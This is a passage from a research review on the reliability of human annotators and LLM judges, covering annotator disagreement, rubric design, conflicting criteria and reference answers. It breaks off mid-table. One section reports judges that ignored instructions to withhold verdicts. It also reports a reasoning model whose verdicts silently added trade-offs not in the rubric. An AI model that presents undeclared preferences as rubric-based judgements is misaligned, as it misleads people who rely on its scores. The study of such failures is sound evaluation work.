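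Suppose GPT-4o was wrong every time another model disagreed with it. Let e be this error rate, h the true rate at which humans go against the principles, and a the measured rate. If humans and GPT-4o err independently, then a = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, which gives h = (a − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

| Assumed error rate of GPT-4o | Human arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Human arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
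| Zero | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of disagreement | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3's rate of disagreement | 19% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, most of the HH-RLHF result remains, but the PKU-SafeRLHF result shrinks by almost half. The test may underestimate GPT-4o's error rate, because it relies on disagreement between models, and models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. Having people judge a sample of pairs on each principle would settle the question.

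"Arbitrary" is also too harsh a word for some of these choices. The LLM annotators could decline to choose, and the measure leaves those pairs out, but every human label marks one response as better. A human annotator who saw no difference between two responses and guessed would go against the consensus half the time. If one consensus pair in five was like that, guessing would account for 10 of the 28.9 percentage points. The human annotators had also never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic has written that it largely let its crowd workers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Someone who picked the clearer of two responses had a reason, though it was not on the list. The safer reading of the 28.9% is that a published list of principles would be a poor guide to what a model learns from the labels, even where the principles agree.

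When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF annotators most often sided with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle took priority in every conflict. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each ranked between 35% and 53% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the annotators.

### Careless, confused or of another opinion

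An annotator who gives an unexpected label may have misread the task, interpreted a vague instruction differently, or understood the instruction but applied different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that each cause needs a different response. Better training and checks help with mistakes, and clearer wording helps with vague instructions. If the values differ, somebody has to decide whose view should count. The usual practice, a majority vote, produces a label without showing which cause led to the disagreement.

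Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the model's reply was safe. They were supposed to rate only the reply, so they seem to have misread the task. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the policy was unclear on how to treat them. Ratings also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded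 by an ice wall, and the model responded with kind words about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The rules can show what a rater reacted to, but not why. A rater who disliked the reply about Mount Everest may have had stronger views on misinformation, or may have read "unsafe" more broadly. Oesterling and colleagues accept that vague wording and different values are often hard to separate, since making the wording precise means choosing between values. With only 350 conversations, some of the differences between groups may also be due to chance.

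Vague wording is easier to test, because researchers can rewrite the instructions and see whether agreement improves. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this as part of a larger comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all doctoral students, and 13 LLMs used the same written instructions to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of graders.

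The students' agreement ranged from 0.87, on whether a text was negative campaigning, to −0.02, on whether it used emotive rhetoric. The models agreed more with the students where the students agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

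The models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided the students. If a share p of the models answers yes, two models picked at random (with repeats allowed) will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability averaged about 0.08 on texts where the students were unanimous and about 0.24 on texts where they were split.

In one study, difficulty in finding the right answer doesn't seem to have been the main reason graders disagreed, because clearer instructions raised their agreement. The task was to decide whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the students and models classified the texts again. The students' agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64. It may have helped that they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but several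 models had neither advantage and still reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

Carelessness adds to the disagreement that unclear rules cause. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers. These workers disagreed most on the same kinds of text, but they agreed with the students less than the LLMs did. LLM annotators also disagree with one another, even though boredom does not affect them. Oesterling and colleagues compared five LLM annotators on responses to questions about drugs and weapons, and any two gave opposite safety labels to 10% to 20% of the responses.

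The result of an evaluation may depend on which graders its designers hire. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers had judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% on which the two groups named opposite winners.

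These figures do not prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. If 80% of all raters, expert or not, preferred one answer and 20% the other, two pairs of raters drawn at random from that population would still choose opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each pair was unanimous. Ruling this out would require comparing two groups of experts, and the dataset has only two experts for each pair of answers.

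Whatever the cause, the labels depended on who gave them, but the ranking of the six models in the dataset stayed the same because the differences mostly averaged out. Jha estimates, however, that switching from experts to crowd workers would have a 28% chance of changing at least one model's position in a ranking of six models, and an 86% chance in a ranking of ten, where the scores are closer together. Averaging protects training less, because the model learns from the individual labels.

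In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) separate carelessness from differences of opinion by looking at each annotator's labels across many items. Their statistical model assumes that attentive members of a group would all give the same label, and that each person is attentive with a certain probability. When members of a group depart from the majority on the same items, the model treats the difference as the group's opinion, but it treats one person's occasional departures from the rest of the group as carelessness.

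In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, majority voting and four more elaborate methods lost more of the minority's opinion as the number of divisive items grew. NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method, which tends to rate dissenting annotators as careless. However, the simulated annotators fit the model's assumptions exactly, and real groups are less uniform. If two members of one group read a vague instruction differently, NUTMEG would probably class one of them as careless, so it is best to fix the instructions first.

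### When more than one score is defensible

Even a single careful rater may find two different scores reasonable for the same output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks hide it by making the rater choose one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose using a response set instead, in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable.

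In an invented example, a hundred people rate two comments as toxic or not toxic, and those who find both answers reasonable choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 40 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Choose "toxic" if forced to pick | 40 | 40 |
| Accept "toxic" as reasonable | 40 | 80 |

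The forced answers are the same for both comments, and a majority vote labels both "not toxic". Yet 80 of the 100 raters think comment B could fairly be called toxic, compared with 40 for comment A. A cautious developer would want to treat the two comments differently.

More raters would not recover the lost information. In the first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues proved that even if no rater makes a mistake, forced answers cannot reveal the response sets unless every possible set has its own option. In the example, forced answers give only the share of raters who choose "toxic", but describing the raters' views takes two numbers. Adding a "maybe" option would solve the problem if raters always used it when both answers are reasonable.

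The loss matters when developers use human labels to choose an LLM judge. Suppose one judge also rates both answers as reasonable for comment B, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Its judgement matches that of 40 of the raters, but it would be scored as wrong against the majority label, while a judge that never detects toxicity would be scored as right. Across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers could, in the worst case, select one that performed 31% worse than the judge chosen by their own method.

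Simulations in the first version suggest that forcing raters to choose can distort the ranking of judges more than careless rating does. Random human mistakes tend to lower every judge's agreement score, so the best judge often still ranks first. A forced choice favours whichever judge breaks ties the way the human raters do.

Asking graders a second question can preserve some of this information. For example, METR's progress estimates showed that many of the human patches rejected under a forced choice were nearly acceptable.

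A score can take into account several possible labels for an output instead of relying on one. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) note in *STABLEVAL* that a majority vote treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous decision, although a slightly different set of raters might have reversed the result. Their method estimates how strict or erratic each rater is, and then how likely each level of quality is for each output. If an output has a 20% chance of being wrong, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct, and these levels earn 0, 0.5 and 1, it scores 0.65. This makes rankings less dependent on which raters were chosen. But the method assumes that every output has one true level of quality, so it treats a defensible minority view as a quirk of the raters who hold it.

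Nakamura and colleagues drop that assumption and report the pass rate as a range. If 60 outputs out of 100 clearly pass, 25 clearly fail and 15 could go either way, the pass rate lies between 60% and 75%. To estimate how many outputs are ambiguous in this way, they suggest using disagreement among several LLMs, then correcting the estimate with a random sample that people have checked. They advise counting doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous output makes the range too narrow. If a large share of the outputs is ambiguous, the range may be too wide to tell two models apart, and the designers would do better to clarify the instructions before collecting more labels.

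## Does a detailed rubric settle the score?

A rubric is the usual way to clarify a grader's instructions. It leaves the grader less to decide, but it rarely settles the score. The grader still has to judge whether an output meets each criterion, and the criteria may not determine which of two outputs is better. A very detailed rubric can make the grading worse by requiring one way of doing a task that can be done in several.

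### One answer, scored by hand

Many recent rubrics are atomic, the term that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, use when every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Each criterion has a weight. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine the answers into a score like this:

S = Σ wₖvₖ ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Faults have negative weights. The second sum includes only the positive weights, so an output with every merit and no faults scores 1.

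HealthBench is OpenAI's set of medical conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) reprint the rubric for a conversation in which a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine positive criteria worth 75 points in total and five penalties of 10 points each.

Suppose an answer tells her to call the staff and get ready to leave, because they will arrange an urgent transfer and every minute counts. It lists heavy bleeding, severe pain between contractions and stalled labour as warning signs. It says that if the umbilical cord comes out first, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back. For a fever, it suggests inhaling steam from boiled neem leaves.

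| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The staff will arrange an urgent transfer | 10 | Yes |
| Time is critical | 9 | Yes |
| Serious warning signs | 9 | Yes |
| If the cord comes first, raise the hips and don't push it back | 7 | Yes |
| Arrange transport with the staff, by ambulance or other means, and follow their guidance | 10 | In part |
| Common complications, with seven examples | 8 | It names four of the seven |
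| Local resources are limited, so seek help | 8 | It covers only the second half |
| What may help in prolonged labour | 7 | No |
| What to do about heavy bleeding after the birth | 7 | No |
| Penalty: unverified treatments | −10 | Yes |

The other four penalties don't apply. Two graders can still follow the rubric and reach different scores: a strict one who gives no credit for the three doubtful criteria gets 25 ÷ 75 = 0.33, while a lenient one who credits all three gets 51 ÷ 75 = 0.68.

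Better drafting would narrow that range. Two of the doubtful criteria each combine several requirements. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, requires its experts to test one thing per criterion, and an independent expert then accepts or rejects each criterion. Such a review might also have caught a near-contradiction in the physicians' rubric. One criterion awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

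Adding up points also lets an answer's strengths offset a serious error. An answer that met all nine positive criteria, and whose only fault was recommending pulling strongly on the baby's head, would score 65 ÷ 75 = 0.87. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a real case of this kind from a Polish legal exam. An LLM judge with the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends listing in advance the errors that should lower the final grade, though nobody has tested whether that would have changed the judge's scores.

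### When the criteria conflict

If every criterion has a fixed weight, the scoring formula always gives a result. But many rubrics list criteria without weights, or with only a rough label. In PRBench, for example, an "important" criterion can carry from 4 to 7 points. If two answers each meet a different important criterion, which one scores higher depends on the exact points an expert assigned to each criterion, which the labels don't show.

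*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
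| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so a judge that picks a winner has added a preference that isn't in the rubric. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" if the judge doesn't declare it.

They propose releasing a verdict only if every permitted weighting gives the same winner. Each criterion counts +1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the weighted sum of these numbers. A wins if its lead is positive under every permitted weighting, and B wins if A's lead is always negative. In the travel example, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so there is no verdict.

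If the designers require only that the weights be positive, this test is very strict. An answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. Designers can decide more cases by narrowing the permitted weights. For example, if there are four criteria and each must weigh between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that is better on three always wins, because those three together weigh at least 0.60 and the fourth weighs at most 0.40, a lead of at least 0.20. If each answer is better on two criteria, the comparison is still undecided.

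Pan and colleagues tried both versions on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also named an overall winner. The strict test gave a verdict in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, so conflicts between criteria can have affected at most 22%. Where the rater had named a winner, the verdict contradicted that choice only 0.9% of the time. Adding a modest, openly declared trade-off, which limited the weights to between 0.20 and 0.40, settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, with 3.9% contradictions among the new verdicts.

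The choice of limits is still a value judgement. If the designers let the weight for trust, ethics and safety go as high as 0.55 and the other weights go as low as 0.10, 238 of the 756 new verdicts disappear. In those cases, the answer that was better on the other three criteria was worse on safety.

### Do judges withhold a verdict when told to?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as additions and unit conversions, with five yes-or-no criteria that include correctness, format and brevity. In 1,345 pairs, each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion. In the main test, the judges saw only whether, for each criterion, answer A alone met it, answer B alone met it or the two were equal. Their instructions were to report conflicts as undetermined and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

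Six models without step-by-step reasoning still named a winner in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict, so they could read the lists.

The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, always the one ahead on more criteria, despite the ban on majority votes. GLM-4-9B's very high rate of unsupported verdicts came mostly from choosing by position instead. In 766 of its 1,091 unsupported verdicts, it named the same label after the swap.

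Reasoning removed nearly all of these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible pattern of five criteria and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. They also got all 3,402 control cases right, so they weren't abstaining every time. For a judge without reasoning, a remedy that uses less compute is to have the model score the criteria and a short program apply the rule. Pan and colleagues recommend this for any judge.

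### What reasoning did not fix

Reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the designers left out. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol judged the answers in 200 of the TradeoffBench conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it picked no winner in any of the 400 judgements. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it picked a winner in 176, and 119 of those judgements (29.8% of the 400) didn't include the trade-off it had made.

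The two conditions also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. A user who asks which answer is better may well want a winner, but anyone reading those 119 verdicts would assume they followed from the rubric.

An explicit rule has limits too, because the judge still scores the criteria. MultiPref is a collection of paired chatbot answers that four people each compared for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In 23 pairs, all four raters agreed on every criterion but the criteria conflicted, so the rule required the judges to withhold a verdict. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and three open-weight models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. None of them broke the rule, because they had scored the criteria differently from the raters and their own scores showed no conflict. The sample is small, but it suggests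 that a rule against weighing the criteria against each other still leaves a judge plenty of discretion in scoring them.

Pan and colleagues found the same thing among people. They applied the strict test to each rater's own criterion scores in 2,707 MultiPref comparisons, and the result contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases. When they replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the disagreement rose to 28.8%. Using just one other rater's scores led to a similar rise, so averaging was not the cause.

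The 0.6% is probably too low. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a rater's overall impression can influence the scores on individual criteria. Someone who already prefers an answer may tick more boxes for it. The 28.8% is less surprising, given how often raters disagree about whole answers. Still, both conditions used the same criteria and rule, and other people's readings of those criteria reversed the winner more than a quarter of the time.

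Designers who can't state their weights could infer them from examples. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices by each of 80 raters to infer which weights that rater might accept. The inferred weights decided another 110 of 4,847 comparisons. The rater had named a winner in 106 of these, and the inferred weights got 16 wrong (15%). That is much better than guessing, but no set of weights could explain even the few earlier choices of two of the raters.

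### Criteria that exclude good answers

Some criteria are clear but wrong for the task. If a rubric writer works from one expert's model answer, the criteria may demand that expert's approach and penalise others that are just as good. Tkachenko and colleagues use a model to write their rubrics and instruct it not to add criteria that are too specific to one approach. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for Python code that reads a CSV file, a table stored as plain text. Python has several suitable tools for this, so the rubric should reward reading the file correctly with any of them. If the user had asked for a particular tool, a criterion requiring it would be right. This is why *RubricBench* (2026), which rates the rigidity of criteria from 1 to 5, notes that a high rating isn't necessarily better.

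*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a way to catch such criteria. In its example, the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27, 29 and 33, and a proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. An answer with two steps is better than a bare "29", but only because the bare answer has no justification at all. Another good answer explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that reason into two steps doesn't improve the answer, so the method rejects the criterion.

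Crediting alternative routes is harder when they differ in length. Nagl imagines a law exam in which question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who argues well for "no" never reaches B. If the examiner marks that student out of 10, the student can get at most 4 points, but marking out of 4 allows full marks for a much shorter answer. Both options are unfair, and the formula doesn't settle which total to use, so Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a rule for such cases.

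Under German law, examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Existing LLM judges may not meet that standard. One German benchmark gave its LLM judge a reference solution and ten general criteria. The judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results that students had reached by a different line of reasoning. Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested an automatic grader of legal answers on valid alternative solutions.

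### Criteria written by a model

Expert rubrics take a long time to write. One Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's review needed about three hours of expert time per item. Developers therefore often ask an LLM to write the criteria, but LLM-written criteria can be worse than none.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had two LLM judges choose the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 human preferences from a collection called PPE. These were the judges' accuracies in per cent:

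| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The 42.9% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, and ties are a likely reason. If both answers meet the same generic criteria, their totals are equal and the judge can't pick a winner. Dhole and Agichtein saw this on HealthBench, where judges often marked broad criteria as met for both good and bad answers.

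Rubrics written after seeing sample answers always did better than those written from the prompt alone, but beat having no rubric only for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. The refined rubrics beat having no rubric in all four cases. To make them, Shen and colleagues took eight sample answers to each prompt and, when more than two met a criterion, split it into narrower ones. They dropped duplicate criteria and any that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Finally, they adjusted the weights so that overlapping criteria didn't count the same merit several times. The average number of criteria on JudgeBench grew from about 7 to about 20. Adding detail therefore improved the judging, provided the details distinguished between real answers. The method assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer, so it could discard a good criterion on a topic where the weaker model does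 well.

### Clearer wording and agreement with people

When LLM judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such criteria helps. Five judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, then used the judges' explanations to rewrite the clauses they had disagreed on most.

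On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses, as a control, left it at about 0.57. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

The experts had rated the summaries under the original guidelines, and the model rewrote the clauses without access to those ratings. It could settle on one reading of an ambiguous clause, but it had no information about which reading the experts had used. Clearer rules did raise agreement between models and people in the political science study by Nakamura and colleagues, but there the people had written the new rules and then applied them. Panels of LLM judges can help designers find ambiguous clauses, but someone whose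 judgement the score is meant to reflect has to say what those clauses mean.

A judge's verdict may also depend too little on the answer being scored. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone, and it beat chance. That could be harmless, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, and a classifier can predict that from the wording.

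Their next experiments are more worrying. They created pairs of answers, one to meet a criterion and one to violate it, and the judge changed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. The small model that wrote the test material may have caused some of the failures, although the researchers checked the material. They argue that the judge's limited ability isn't the explanation, but the only judge they tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Running the same reversals on a current judge would be an easy check before relying on its scores.

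### When rubrics helped

Criteria work best when an expert has written them for the particular task. In one German study that Nagl reviews, a marking scheme and a sample solution together raised the agreement between an LLM judge and human graders from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On four US law school finals, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 with only a simple prompt. A marking scheme also made human graders more consistent in another German study, where their marks for the same exam script spread over 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

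There are exceptions. In the first German study, which had only 87 scripts, the same additions lowered the agreement of a different model, GPT-5.1.

Dhole and Agichtein compared criteria at several levels of detail on HealthBench. LLM judges were best at telling good answers from bad ones when they used the physicians' criteria for that specific question, worse with criteria shared across many questions, and worst with no criteria. However, the test favoured specific criteria because the bad answers came from a model that had followed the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. Such answers tend to miss the point of the question, which is what question-specific criteria detect.

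How the judge receives the criteria also matters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as judges of student essays and of whether outputs followed instructions. They measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

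Asking about each criterion in a separate call helped most on the instruction task. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.46 with separate calls and 0.17 when it answered all the questions at once, and Llama's figures were almost the same. With all the questions in one prompt, the models leaned heavily towards "yes". On the essays, separate calls helped in most comparisons but by much less.

Concrete examples helped under narrower conditions. Three scored sample essays and some added context raised GPT-4o's agreement on word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 for one essay question, but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. On the instruction task, examples did little for either model when it judged criteria separately, probably because each instruction had its own criteria and the examples illustrated different ones. The sample essays, by contrast, answered the same question as the essays being marked and shared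 their criteria.

Dividing the judgement into smaller parts did not reliably improve scoring. On the instruction task, GPT-4o agreed with people more when both gave one overall score (0.54) than when both answered a list of questions (0.46). Huynh and colleagues suspect this is because they combined the answers by taking the share of "yes" answers, which treated every requirement as equally important. For essays, separate criteria helped most where the overall rubric was very complex.

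Graders tend to agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, but Nagl cautions that this is partly because coarse labels discard information. Two graders may both tick "explains the risk" for an excellent explanation and for a barely adequate one.

That loss may explain why rubrics did poorly in the study by Yang and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, varying qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Lawyers either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or compared them in pairs. Pairwise choices favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores, with ties counted as half. A pairwise choice also took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. Compared criterion by criterion, the two answers in a pair earned the same points about three quarters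 of the time, so most criteria did not register the differences the researchers had created.

Length complicates the result, because the better answers were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 pairs, they estimated that about 66% of the pairwise advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave a pairwise success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too harsh on pairwise comparison, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer and the rubric scores may also have benefited from length. Lawyers would need to score the length-reversed answers with the rubrics to settle the comparison.

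## Does an LLM judge follow the reference it is given?

Most LLM judges follow a correct reference, and having one makes them more accurate. When the reference contradicts what a judge learned in training, how often judges follow it varies widely. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o went against such references about half the time and GPT-5 about one time in twenty. Following the reference isn't always better, though, because some reference answers are wrong.

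### What a correct reference adds

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions with definite answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a worked answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose references GPT-4 had written. They first had to correct 15 of these references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers set aside the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

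Five of the six models then judged the responses. Each had already answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas between three of the judges and the human annotators:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
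| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human reference closed most of that gap, and with one, the small Qwen model agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did without one. (The rows cover different responses, so the 0.81 doesn't mean that GPT-4o judges best where it knows least.)

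A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a supplied reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answered the question first and then used their answer as the reference. This helped them catch wrong answers when they knew the right one, but judges that were confident in a wrong answer penalised correct ones.

The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked, 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, and 0.46 with no reference. A plausible wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one, as kappa fell to 0.21 when people had edited the human references to reach a false conclusion.

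References also help when there is no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 11 open-weight judges chose the better of two responses, with a GPT-4o response as the reference. They matched the human choice 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% without a reference. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%.

Greater accuracy could explain all of that extra agreement. Two judges that are each right 73.7% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would agree on 61% of the pairs. At 79.1% accuracy they would agree on 67%, a rise of about 6 points, which is slightly more than the 4.8 observed.

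References helped the weakest judges most. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Stronger judges needed better references. On a set of deliberately misleading responses, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with one it wrote itself and 88.4% with one that a person had corrected. Using more references added little. A majority vote over judgements made with different references scored 78.9%, compared with 78.2% for a single reference. The instructions mattered more than the number of references. An older prompt that supplied a reference with little guidance on how to use it raised accuracy by less than 2 points over a similar prompt with no reference.

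### Ratings without a reference

Scores for single responses are especially unreliable when the judge has nothing to compare them with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Depending on the judge, 40% to 80% of the ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating for that response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to about 27%.

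Part of the instability came from a setting that makes a model vary its output. Turning it off would make the ratings repeatable but wouldn't separate the tied responses. Girrbach and colleagues did not test ratings with a reference, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* did. It used ratings out of five to infer which of two responses was better, and a reference raised the open-weight judges' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%.

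An accurate reference can still mislead a judge if it is incomplete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a judge look for errors in summaries of articles. A judge that saw a model summary instead of the article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge that saw neither. The model summary was accurate but left out many true details. When another summary included one of those details, the judge reported the sentence as unsupported.

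### The swapped-reference experiment

None of this shows whether a judge follows a reference when there is reason to doubt it. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with false ones.

The experiment used about 3,450 short-answer questions from four datasets, each paired with a false replacement for its stored answer. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and its stored answer is Shere Khan. A random swap used an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, which replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a mistake a person might make, supplied by GPT-5. The experiment included only replacements that the judges themselves considered wrong.

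GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one stating the original answer and one stating the replacement. Each answer was paired with each of the two references, making four pairings. The judge had to decide whether the answer agreed with the reference, regardless of whether either was true. The table shows how often three judges gave the verdict their instructions required on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps.

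| Reference | Answer being graded | Required verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
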